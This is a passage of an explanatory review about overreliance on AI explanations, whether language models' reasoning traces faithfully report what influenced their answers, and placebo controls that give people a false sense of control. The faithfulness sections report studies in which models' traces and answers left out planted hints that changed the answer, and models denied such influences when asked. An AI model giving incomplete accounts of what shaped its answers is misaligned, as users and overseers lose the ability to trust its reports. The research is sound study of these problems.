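3. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version.
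4. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from one cent to 50 cents reduced overreliance.
5. Participants would give up more pay to have the explanation when the maze was harder, and more for a highlighted path than for a written one.

The third result is weaker evidence, because a system that can colour its own mistakes blue has already detected them and could correct them. The difference in results between highlighted and written paths is better evidence. Both give the same route, so the difference must come from how easily people can check it against the maze.

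This account explains several earlier results. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the reviews in Bansal's experiment were too easy for explanations to save much work, while the LSAT arguments were too hard to check. They also discuss interfaces that make people think before accepting advice, for example by delaying it. These reduced overreliance where simple explanations had not, perhaps because they made it less convenient to accept the answer. In a study of open-ended questions, where finding an answer without help takes more work, explanations helped people spot errors.

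The explanations in Bansal's and Kim's experiments made people agree more often with wrong answers, so they must have been persuasive. The effort of checking can't account for this increase, because an explanation that nobody checks should leave overreliance unchanged, as the written paths did. The empty explanations in the diet app must have been persuasive too, since they gave users nothing to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a research review, separates features that make an answer easier to check from those that make it seem more authoritative or complete. Kim's clickable sources can do the former, while supporting details without a source mostly do the latter.

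Making checking easier may also help less outside a laboratory. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people who learn from one another whether to check. In the riskiest range of settings, the effort of checking was one of the strongest influences on overreliance, but reducing that effort alone did not reduce "regret", the model's measure of the harm from relying wrongly. The simulation used no data from real users.

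Anyone who follows the maze path to the exit without crossing a wall has proved the answer right, but most explanations of AI decisions don't allow such a check. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites a 2024 argument by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld that explanations rarely help people and AI outperform either alone because the explanations do not let people verify the answer. SHAP contributions have this weakness, as Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge. A lender can read that a missed payment added 25 points to a borrower's risk, and confirm that the points add up, without learning whether the borrower is likely to repay.

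## The reasoning that language models show to users

A chatbot can show the steps to its answer in ordinary sentences, which look easier to check than a list of SHAP contributions. Before answering, many current language models produce a reasoning trace, intermediate text in which the model restates the problem, tries approaches and corrects mistakes. The model then writes its answer with the trace as part of its input, so the trace can influence the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) confirms this with an experiment on three models, in which inserting hints into the traces reliably changed the answers across 45,000 samples. However, a trace that influences the answer can still omit other things that influenced it.

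Whether users see the trace depends on the model's provider. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026) reports that OpenAI's interface for developers supplies summaries and keeps the trace itself unreadable, while the interfaces for Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3 return the full text. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) notes that ChatGPT typically puts its reasoning in a drop-down panel that users can leave closed.

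| Display | What the user can read | What stays out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | The conclusion, sometimes with reasons | The trace and the computation |
| Answer with a summary | A short version of the trace | Most of the trace, and the computation |
| Answer with the full trace | All the intermediate text | The computation that produced each word of the trace and the answer |

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that the reasoning summaries shown to users of Claude models contain roughly a fifth as much text as the hidden reasoning and sometimes miss its substance.

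### How researchers test faithfulness

A faithful explanation reports what determined the output. A model's computation is a vast number of unlabeled arithmetic operations, so researchers cannot test faithfulness by comparing a reasoning trace with it directly. They change something that alters the answer and check whether the trace mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran such a test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions.

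1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the trace treats the hint as a reason for the answer.

If a hint switches 200 answers and 150 of the traces give it as a reason, the faithfulness rate is 75%.

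Young adapted the test from a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, who found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In Young's test, the rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently do better. Traces gave the hint as a reason in 79.4% of cases when it supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answer key, but in only 35.5% when it told the model that it had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation.

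These percentages depend heavily on the details of the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's version, nearly twice its 2025 score. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and that the company may have updated the model. Scoring the same traces with a second method, which began with a keyword search, raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6% and Qwen3.5-27B's rate from 68.3% to 98.9%. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often someone's own chatbot will leave out an influence on its answer. The finding that every model left out the hint some of the time is more robust.

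### Hints that appear in the trace but not in the answer

People who read only the answer miss much more than people who also read the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer and searched for references to the hint.

| | Answer refers to the hint | Answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Trace refers to the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Trace does not | 0.5% | 11.8% |

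Someone who read only the answer would find no reference to the hint in about 67% of these cases, compared with about 12% for someone who read the whole trace. In Young's similar comparison, GPT-OSS-120B's traces referred to the hint 93% of the time, and its answers never did. Keyword searches can overcount references, since they would include a trace that mentions the professor only to dismiss the professor's opinion. But they can overcount in answers too, so this can't easily explain the difference.

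Asking the chatbot what influenced its answer is not a reliable check either. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* found that models systematically left out the influence of the inserted text when asked about it directly.

### Influences that nobody planted

Planted hints may be a poor model of everyday use, since few users paste a supposed answer key into their question. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in response to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. They sampled 30 responses to each version, which makes it easier to separate an edit's effect from random variation.

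In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses; in the original case, it gave the range as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 responses. The original names had led it to the wrong answer, although they don't affect what the code does.

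Most of these experiments used models without a reasoning trace. When Karvonen and colleagues applied the method to reasoning models, they found naturally occurring cases of unfaithful traces and many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict from the trace. They also warn against generalising from planted hints, citing a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points with such hints but by only 2 on more general questions.

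Showing more of a model's computation may not help yet. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent three tools for reading a model's internal activity and asked it to predict whether an edit would change the model's behaviour. The agent did no better than one that saw only the conversation.

### Accepting right and wrong answers

An unfaithful trace could still help a user decide whether to accept an answer. A proof can be valid even if the model found the answer some other way, and an obvious mistake in the trace is a reason to doubt the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether people could use traces this way when they could not easily solve the problem themselves.

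They recruited 125 high school graduates and gave each of them eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four of the eight correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. They were divided at random into five groups of 25, and each group saw a different display:

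- the answer alone;
- the answer with a summary of the trace;
- the answer with the full trace;
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, which argued that it was right;
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, which argued both for and against it.

Palod and colleagues report precision (P), the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall (R), the share of right answers that people accepted. Because half the answers were wrong, these determine the share of wrong answers that people accepted:

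wrong answers accepted = R × (1 − P) / P

For the full trace, this is 0.760 × 0.421 / 0.579, or about 55%. The same calculation for each group gives the third column of the table.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference, in points | Explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 61% | 53% | 8 | – |
| Summary | 65% | 52% | 13 | 64% |
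| Full trace | 76% | 55% | 21 | 57% |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 17 | 83% |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 21 | 72% |

The paper also gives acceptance rates directly, and they are within a point and a half of these.

### Whether the trace was "persuasive but not informative"

The table does not support Palod and colleagues' description of traces, which they apply to one-sided explanations too, as "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they lead people to accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. Compared with the answer alone, the trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only 2. If it had merely persuaded people, both should have risen by similar amounts. People who saw the trace judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same as those who saw the two-sided explanation, compared with 53.8% for those who saw only the answer.

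The paper's measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, supports the same conclusion. It was highest when participants saw only the answer, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% when they saw the trace. Palod and colleagues attribute the high figure to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to tell whether an answer shown alone was correct. That is plausible, but it implies that the trace gave them useful information.

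The sample is too small to establish that traces are informative. Each acceptance rate rests on about 100 judgments. If those judgments were independent, the 95% margin of error on a difference between two groups would be about 14 points, and it is probably wider because each person made several of them. The true effect behind the 2-point rise in accepted wrong answers could therefore be a substantial increase or decrease. The 15-point rise for right answers only just exceeds the margin, and the paper reports no significance tests for its comparisons. The improvement in telling right from wrong, from 8 points to 21, is within its margin of about 19 points.

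The advantage of the two-sided explanation is just as uncertain. Its readers accepted wrong answers least often, but their rate was only about 6 points lower than that of people who saw the answer alone. The explanation may work partly by making people more doubtful in general, since its readers also accepted fewer right answers than readers of the trace. In one example, the answer to a calculus problem was right, and the case against it listed mistakes that someone could make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, without showing that anyone had made them.

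The last column of the table is the clearest sign of an illusion of understanding. A different model wrote the one-sided explanations from only the question and the answer, so they contained no record of how DeepSeek-R1 had reached that answer. Yet participants said that 83% of these explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% of the traces. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), readers rated DeepSeek-R1's raw traces the least comprehensible and most demanding of the formats tested, and found summaries easier to follow.

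When participants found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, compared with 36% when they did not. They were also less accurate at judging whether the answers were correct (56% versus 67%). This does not establish that finding a trace helpful makes people careless, because Palod and colleagues asked about helpfulness after participants had judged the answer. Participants who had already accepted an answer may have been more inclined to call its reasoning helpful.

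### Summaries that raise trust without improving results

Fernandes and colleagues ran a larger experiment, in which 559 people used an AI chat to solve ten logic problems like those on the LSAT. The AI answered five correctly. One group saw only the answers, another also saw summaries of the reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning trace first and had to press a button to reveal the answer.

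Summaries of the reasoning made no difference to performance and full traces made it worse, although the researchers had predicted before collecting data that both would improve it. People who saw summaries trusted the AI more and found it more enjoyable to use. All three groups overestimated how well they had done, and the group that saw full traces did so the most.

The comparison between answers alone and answers with summaries is stronger, because GPT-5 produced both. The full traces came from a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. Fernandes and colleagues chose problems on which the two models performed equally well, but the models' reasoning could still differ in quality, and the button was another difference. These differences may explain the conflict with Palod's study, where the trace appeared to help. Palod's participants also had an easier task, since they only had to judge an answer, not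 choose one.

The two studies are easier to reconcile on summaries, which are what most users of commercial assistants see. Neither found that summaries clearly improved people's decisions. However, participants who received summaries saw them without having to open anything, so neither study shows the effect of putting a summary in a closed panel.

### Missing steps and confident wording

To judge an answer from its reasoning, readers have to notice faults in that reasoning. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested which faults people notice. Each of 800 participants saw a picture and a description of a social situation, with an AI's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest had one planted error. The researchers also varied the tone, using words such as "might" to sound hedged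 and "definitely" to sound confident.

| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Average trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 16% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 2.22 |

When the reasoning was sound, 16% of people still reported an error. A missing step raised that rate by only about 24 percentage points, while the other errors raised it by more than 50. Unlike a contradiction or an invented detail, a missing step leaves nothing in the text for the reader to find. People who missed a planted error trusted the AI almost as much as those who had seen sound reasoning. Missing steps were also the most common fault in reasoning that six AI models produced without any planted errors.

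This makes it less likely that careful readers will catch unfaithful reasoning. A trace that leaves out the professor's hint also has an omission, and it is harder to spot if the remaining steps form a complete argument. Park's participants could compare the reasoning with the picture, and they were asked directly whether the reasoning contained an error. People reading a chatbot's reasoning at home usually aren't asked to look for errors.

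Confident wording made people report errors less often (40.5%, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 50.4% for hedged wording). Average trust was 2.70 for both confident and neutral wording, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the change. The error-reporting rates appear to include responses to sound reasoning, because the detection rate for the three planted errors alone was about 58%. Some of the drop could therefore be due to fewer false alarms, although Park and colleagues report that the effect was strongest for missing steps.

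In a fact-checking experiment by Sun, Wei and colleagues (*Seeing the Reasoning*, 2026), participants nevertheless wanted indicators of certainty. They said they used a model's reasons mainly to check its output and decide how far to trust it. Park's results suggest that an indicator should reflect how often the model is right, since confident words alone can discourage checking.

### Ways of laying out the reasoning

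In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested six ways of presenting reasoning on 50 participants. GPT-5 generated all the material, and the researchers kept only problems it had answered correctly in every format. They planted a wrong calculation or false premise in some versions and asked participants to find the error.

| Layout | Located the planted error | Reported an error in correct reasoning | Preferred this layout overall |
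|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Subproblems solved in order | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Most common result of several chains | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plan followed by its steps | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| General template applied to the problem | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

Participants most often preferred a plan followed by its steps, but this layout was one of the worst for finding errors. Headings and plans may make reasoning look organised without making any step easier to check. Participants rated the plain chain the easiest to understand, so their ratings of individual layouts were a better guide than their overall preference to which layouts helped them find errors.

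The false-alarm rates come from very few judgments. Each participant judged each layout once in this part of the study. If each layout had 26 correct versions, rates of 7.7% and 19.2% would mean two and five false alarms. The difference in locating errors is much larger, but participants saw the same problem in all six layouts. They could sometimes find an error by remembering a correct version, and an error may have been more obvious in one layout than in another.

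The effort of checking, which mattered so much in the maze experiments, could account for much of the difference between Lim's results and Palod's, whose participants found the full trace the least helpful display. Lim's reasoning had about four steps on average, which is closer in length to Palod's summaries than to DeepSeek-R1's full traces, which go back and forth and check the same point several times. Lim's problems included arithmetic that participants could check line by line, whereas Palod chose problems that most participants could not solve. Lim's planted errors were also visible in the text, so the 95.5% success rate is weak evidence of whether users would notice missing steps or hidden influences.

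Both studies find that the display people like best does not necessarily help them judge best. In Palod's study, people accepted wrong answers most often when shown the explanation that was most often called helpful.

### Reasoning that users can edit

Some interfaces let users change the reasoning as well as read it. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a prototype that turns a reasoning trace into a tree of topics. Someone planning a holiday can delete a branch about beaches, add one about museums, or answer a question about their budget before the model writes its final response. In a study, 16 participants reported more control over the reasoning and more confidence in their final decision with Hippo than with a simpler editable interface.

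These ratings measure how much control users feel they have. The experiments that inserted text into traces suggest that editing can also give users some actual control, because changes to the trace changed the answers. But this works only if the edit reaches the text that the model uses. Conklin and North warn that the model may still receive the content of a passage removed from the screen, because it may survive in an earlier answer, a summary or encrypted data that the user cannot open. They propose comparing such edits with ordinary follow-up messages, with repeated responses to each, to see whether the requested change occurs and whether the deleted material comes back.

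## Settings and buttons that make people feel in control

Hippo's users felt more in control, but their ratings do not measure how much their edits changed the answer. An extreme case of this problem is a placebo control, a setting or button that appears to work but does not perform its labeled function, such as an elevator's "door close" button that the building's owner has disabled. Research on why people feel in control of outcomes they cannot affect began with games of chance.

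### Langer's lottery tickets

Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, defined the illusion as expecting a higher chance of success than the objective odds justify. She predicted that features of games of skill (competition, choice, familiarity and involvement) would make people overconfident in games of chance.

Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, describe the best known of Langer's six studies on the illusion of control. Office workers bought $1 lottery tickets with pictures of football players on them. Langer let 27 people choose their ticket and gave 26 others a ticket matched to one a chooser had picked. Just before the draw, she offered to buy the tickets back at a price they named. Choosers asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96. If the price reflected only the perceived chance of winning,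 the choosers must have thought their chance was more than four times as high.

In another study, some people learned their lottery ticket's three numbers over several days and others learned them all at once. Langer then offered to exchange everyone's ticket for one in a different lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of the others. The illusion could therefore lead people to turn down a better chance of winning.

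However, a price is an indirect measure of what someone believes about the odds. In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons point out that choosers may have liked the player on their ticket, or expected to feel terrible if they sold a ticket they had picked and it then won. Either would raise the price without any illusion about the odds. The result has also been hard to repeat. A 1995 article by Kühberger and colleagues, quoted in *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), reports four failed attempts to replicate Langer's findings and related ones.

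### Whether choosing causes the illusion

Klusowski and colleagues ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people, expecting to confirm that choosing gives people an illusion of control. In the first seven, people either chose or received numbers or colours in a lottery. They played for small sums, partly because earlier research had suggested the illusion was more likely with small stakes. Choosers did not feel more likely to win, and they did not bet more. Two experiments with identical-looking chocolates also found no effect, even when people ate the chocolate.

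An insensitive measure would have given the same results, so the researchers checked whether bets rose when choosing gave people real control. When all six numbers in a lottery had a 35% chance of winning, people bet 18 cents on average whether or not they could choose their number. When the chances ranged from 10% to 60% and people could see which number was best, those who could choose bet 25 cents on average and the others bet 20.

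In four later experiments, most participants correctly estimated the chance that their box contained a $1 bonus. A minority produced an average difference that looked like the illusion of control. With three boxes, people who chose their box gave it a 35.6% chance on average, while people who received one at random gave theirs 32.1%.

This can happen even if choosing changes nobody's mind. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 80% of people think the three boxes are equally likely to win, and 20% have a hunch that one particular box has a 50% chance and the others 25% each. People with a hunch will pick their favourite if they can.

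- With a choice, the average estimate for one's own box is 0.8 × 33.3% + 0.2 × 50%, or 36.7%.
- With random assignment, people with a hunch get their favourite only a third of the time. Their average estimate is 33.3%, the same as everyone else's.

The choosers' average is 3.4 points higher, although each person's belief is unchanged. To test this account, Klusowski and colleagues looked at the box each person considered most likely to win. If choosing creates an illusion, people should give that box a higher estimate after choosing than before choosing or after receiving a box at random. The last two experiments made both comparisons and found that people chose boxes they already believed were better, a result Clark and Wohl regard as a major insight.

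Clark and Wohl accept that choosing by itself does little, but they doubt that this refutes Langer. Real lottery players pick family birthdays because they consider those numbers special, and avoid 1-2-3-4-5-6 because they wrongly think it less likely to win. They too held their beliefs before they chose. Clark and Wohl see choice as one of many things that can strengthen a feeling that a game involves more than chance. The experiments with boxes and dice also lacked much of what a machine can offer, such as a button to press at the right moment.

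### Buttons that do nothing

The "stopper" button on a slot machine lets the gambler brake the spinning reels, but the machine has already determined the result when the reels start to turn. Clark and Wohl report that many gamblers who win after using it still feel strongly that they caused the win. Some newer machines also let gamblers choose how many lines to bet on. Playing more lines produces small wins more often, but the overall rate of return stays the same.

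People may feel in control of a button that does nothing because they learn from how often an action and a good outcome occur together. Suppose an elevator's doors close within five seconds on 90% of rides, whether or not anyone presses the button. A person who presses it on all of her 20 rides will see the doors close promptly about 18 times. To discover that the button does nothing, she would have to leave it alone on some rides. Clark and Wohl note that frequent pressing and frequent good outcomes both encourage this kind of mistake, and that instructions to think analytically have reduced it.

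A false feeling of control can also help people. In an experiment that Clark and Wohl describe, patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can cause intense anxiety. Some were given a dial and told it could lower the gas level. They had fewer panic symptoms and felt less anxious than the others, even though the dial had no effect.

### A slider that shuffles the feed

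Placebo effects are likely in social media settings because users can seldom tell whether a setting has worked. Someone who clicks "see fewer posts like this" does not know what the feed would have contained otherwise. In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) used interviews and an online experiment to study how people react to such settings. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, whether the controls worked or behaved randomly. According to a later paper that Vaccaro co-wrote, a slider that shuffled posts at random raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale.

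When the feed did not match their expectations, people often blamed themselves, even if the control was random. Someone who thinks they set the slider wrong has no reason to suspect that the slider is random, so a bad result doesn't necessarily weaken the illusion of control.

The later paper, *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), tested why a random slider might satisfy people. In the experiment, 762 people browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had a working slider with seven positions, each showing posts from a different range of popularity, measured by likes. Others had a placebo slider that looked the same but showed a different seventh of the shuffled posts at each position. Both sliders were off until the user turned them on. Other participants had no setting and saw the feed in either chronological or shuffled order,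 and another group had a button that only swapped the first two threads.

Each of four possible explanations predicted a different result.

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation: people expect a slider to improve the feed, so they see an improvement | People who use either slider feel more in control and therefore more satisfied | Users of both sliders showed a slight increase |
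| Clicking: people have learned to associate clicking with satisfaction | People who click are more satisfied without feeling more in control, even with the swap button | No clear increase |
| Having the option: people value being able to take control | People with a slider feel more in control and more satisfied even if they never use it | No increase |
| Randomness: a shuffled feed has more variety | People with a shuffled feed and no setting are more satisfied than those with a feed in order of time | No increase |

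The results supported only the expectation account, and the effect was small. Using the placebo slider raised the estimated probability that someone felt in control from 8% to 12%. Satisfaction differed by at most 0.13 points on a seven-point scale between any two of the five groups. That difference was between the working slider and the shuffled feed with no setting, so the placebo slider's average effect on satisfaction was smaller.

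Those averages include everyone who had a slider, and only about 30% of them used it. If the whole 0.13-point gain came from the 32% who used the working slider, their average gain would be about 0.4 points. This rough calculation suggests that low use explains only part of the difference from the earlier result.

The support for expectation is also indirect. Hsu and colleagues did not ask people what they expected, because asking can change expectations. They assigned the sliders at random, but participants chose whether to use them, and those who did may have differed from those who did not. The researchers adjusted for some differences, such as how much people generally feel in charge of their lives, but could not rule out others.

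### Why the two studies disagree

Hsu and colleagues suspected that their choice of participants had affected the results, since most had viewed posts on topics they selected rather than their own Twitter feeds. They therefore analysed 123 Twitter users who had seen their own feeds, most of them from two follow-up experiments. More than 60% of those with a slider used it, but on average people with a working slider were no more satisfied than those with no setting. The largest plausible increase in satisfaction was 0.43 points.

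A difference in the feeds may matter more. Vaccaro's participants saw ten posts at a time, and moving the slider brought up others. Hsu's participants could scroll through an endless feed, so they did not need the slider to find something new. If this explains the gap, some of the satisfaction in the 2018 study was a reasonable response to a real benefit, because the random slider gave people more to read even though it did not sort posts by popularity as its label implied. Hsu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

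In the follow-up data, participants with a slider they never touched felt more in control than those without one, but they were no more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues suggest that "I felt in control" can mean either "I could have changed the feed" or "I did change the feed", and that perhaps only the second feeling makes people like the feed more. Both feelings can be mistaken if the slider is a placebo, but users can have the first without seeing any result.

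Outside experiments, many people never use such settings. *How does the design of social media content controls shape users' choice?* cites a 2024 finding by the British regulator Ofcom that only about a quarter of social media users say they have ever used the controls for sensitive content. A placebo setting that works only on people who use it would therefore have little effect on many users. Both slider studies also concern short sessions with immediate feedback, whereas a platform's settings may take effect days later or show no result.

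### Feedback that a system ignores

Correcting a system can also make people feel that they are shaping it. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) tested whether people see a system differently when they believe it learns from their corrections. In one experiment, 107 people reviewed three rounds of 30 pictures in which a simulated AI had marked human faces. In half of the conditions, participants were falsely told that the AI would update itself from their feedback, and they waited 45 seconds between rounds for the supposed update. The AI's accuracy stayed at 80% throughout.

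People in these conditions leaned towards believing that the system used their feedback correctly, with an average rating of 4.71 out of 7. Yet the false statement did not significantly change their trust or how accurate they thought the AI was. Participants who had to fix its mistakes by redrawing the boxes around faces had a more negative view of how the system had changed than those who only marked each picture right or wrong. According to the paper's abstract, such corrections also lowered trust, but the detailed results of this experiment show no significant effect.

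Two further experiments used a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Participants thought the program became more accurate over three rounds, although its accuracy did not change. People who had not been told of any updates to the program saw the same improvement, so an illusion of having taught it does not seem to explain the result. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that participants had become more accepting of the program's reasoning. Without the group that gave no feedback, a researcher could easily have attributed the imagined improvement to a feeling of control.

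### A little real control over a forecast

Even a working setting can affect people more than it affects the system. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) studied people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes, even when it forecasts better than they do. In three studies, participants earned money for accurate forecasts and chose between their own forecasts and an imperfect algorithm's. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result.

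People still preferred an algorithm they could change when Dietvorst and colleagues severely limited the changes they could make. Participants seemed to care about having some control, and having more of it added little.

Letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts within limits can improve accuracy if they would otherwise refuse to use it. In a hypothetical example, a person's own forecasts are off by 20 points on average and the algorithm's by 12, but she will use the algorithm only if she can change each forecast by up to 5 points. Even if she moved every forecast 5 points in the wrong direction, the average error would be 17, which is still better than 20. If the limit were 15 points, her changes could raise the average error to as much as 27, and she might have done better alone.

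This result does not conflict with Honeycutt's, because it concerns reliance, while Honeycutt's concerns trust and perceived accuracy. A person may use a system she can adjust without believing it is any more accurate. The benefit also depends on the algorithm being better than the person. If the algorithm were worse, being able to make the same small adjustment could lead her to adopt forecasts she would have been right to reject.

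### Privacy settings and disclosure

Social media companies also offer settings that limit who can see what a user shares. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2010) suggested in *Misplaced Confidences* that such control can make people less careful. In three online surveys of university students, they varied how much control participants had over the publication of their personal information, but not over who could then access and use it. According to Carnegie Mellon University (2012), where the researchers worked, people with more privacy controls shared more sensitive information with larger and possibly riskier audiences.

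Whether this leaves someone worse off depends on two quantities, the number of sensitive items she shares and the chance that each one reaches someone who misuses it. Take a user who shares 5 items, each with a 10% chance of misuse, for an expected 0.5 misused items. A new setting reduces the chance to 6%, and she feels safe enough to share 10. The expected number rises to 0.6, even though the setting works. In general, if a setting reduces the risk per item by a fraction r, she loses the protection once her sharing grows by a factor of more than

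1 / (1 − r)

With a 40% reduction, as here, the factor is 1.67. If the setting does not reduce the risk that concerns her, r is 0 and any extra sharing adds to that risk. The surveys were close to this case, because people had control over publication but no additional control over what others did next.

People get something out of posting, so a setting that really protects them is a good reason to share more. Their mistake is to assume that controlling one step means controlling the whole process. Hsu and colleagues give the example of Facebook's "Friends Only" setting, which did not stop the company from passing users' data to outside apps that their friends used. A lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed. They also cite research in which some Facebook users believed that turning off personalised advertisements would stop the company from tracking them online.

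### Measuring agency by judged time

Most of these studies measured felt control by asking about it, and the slider results show how ambiguous the answers can be. Psychologists also measure the sense of agency indirectly. A participant presses a key, a tone sounds a fraction of a second later, and she estimates the delay. People tend to perceive a deliberate action and its effect as closer together in time than they are. The measure is the size of that compression:

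compression = actual interval − judged interval

If a tone sounds 500 milliseconds after a user acts and she judges the delay to be 380 milliseconds, she has compressed it by 120 milliseconds. If she judges it to be 450 milliseconds when a machine does more of the work, she has compressed it by only 50 milliseconds, which researchers interpret as a weaker sense of agency.

In 2012, Bruno Berberian and colleagues used this method in a simulated aircraft task with several levels of autopilot. As the autopilot did more, participants' estimates of the time between action and effect were less compressed, and they rated their own control lower. The agreement between the two measures is some evidence that the ratings didn't just reflect how people understood the question. But time estimates still measure felt rather than actual control.

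The method also needs a distinct action followed by a distinct effect, which a social media feed seldom provides. As a rough substitute, Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026), in *Am I in Control?*, asked 20 TikTok users to estimate how long they had been browsing. The researchers also gave participants a questionnaire about agency. Each person used four versions of the feed for 4 to 12 minutes.

| Version of the feed | Average agency score | Average overestimate of the session's length |
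|---|---|---|
| Standard TikTok | 4.56 | 271 seconds |
| "Load more" button in place of endless scrolling | 4.75 | 277 seconds |
| Videos play only when the user clicks | 5.25 | 200 seconds |
| Both changes | 5.20 | 187 seconds |

The two versions with click-to-play raised the agency score significantly, but the "load more" button did not. Time estimates varied so much between people that they are only suggestive. It is also unclear what the estimates measure, because deeply absorbed people usually underestimate how long they have spent, but these users overestimated it. Monge Roffarello and De Luca suggest that many short, unrelated videos make a session feel fragmented.

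Clicking to play gives users actual control over when a video starts, so the higher ratings may be accurate. But the experiment's browser extension did not change how TikTok chooses videos, and a user could mistake control over playback for control over recommendations. Participants mostly preferred the "load more" button because it interrupted them less, and one said they opened TikTok "to let myself be carried along."

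### Information and control without commands

A passenger in an automated car may have no buttons or settings to use. *Automation's Not Perfect But Neither Are We* (2023) reports an online study of 99 people and a short experiment with 21, which suggest that people feel more in control when they receive more information about the vehicle's behaviour and when that information sounds more human. Hearing that the car is about to brake does not let the passenger prevent it, and the paper describes the increased sense of control as potentially illusory.

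An announcement that the car is about to brake lets a passenger predict the braking, and she may mean this when she says she feels in control. Prediction is useful if she has to take over in an emergency, because she must know what the car is about to do before she can tell that it is wrong. Her feeling of control is harder to justify if she cannot intervene, or if the announcement's friendly wording makes her more confident without giving her more information. A study could separate these cases by asking passengers to predict the car's next move and then testing whether they can change it.

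With robots that feed people with disabilities, the situation is the opposite, because the user has some control but gives no commands. In *Control Without Control*, Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026) analysed comments from people who had tried two such robots. The first used sensors in glasses to detect chewing, talking and head movements, and waited until the user seemed ready for the next bite. The second adjusted its speed and distance according to facial expressions and other signs of discomfort. Of the comments relevant to control, 11 of 15 about the first robot and 13 of 15 about the second described feeling in control when the robot responded to the user.

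That feeling has a real basis, because chewing does make the robot wait. These users had more actual control than someone pressing a disabled elevator button. Their control was imperfect, however. One participant found that the robot sometimes failed to detect chewing, so they had to watch it more closely. The evidence is limited to selected comments, and only one researcher coded the comments for each robot. Only two of the 43 participants had motor impairments.

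### Software assistants that do the task or guide the user

An AI assistant that performs a whole task at once gives its user fewer chances to intervene. Khurana, Su and colleagues compared two assistants for Google Sheets and the design program Figma in *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (2025). The automatic assistant tried to complete the whole task from a typed request. The guided assistant gave illustrated steps and offered to automate the simple ones. The user started each automated step and could correct its details first, somewhat like responding to an AI agent's permission prompts.

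Twenty people used both. Eighteen felt more in control with the guided assistant in Sheets, and 16 did in Figma. They also made more progress with it.

| | Automatic assistant | Guided assistant |
|---|---|---|
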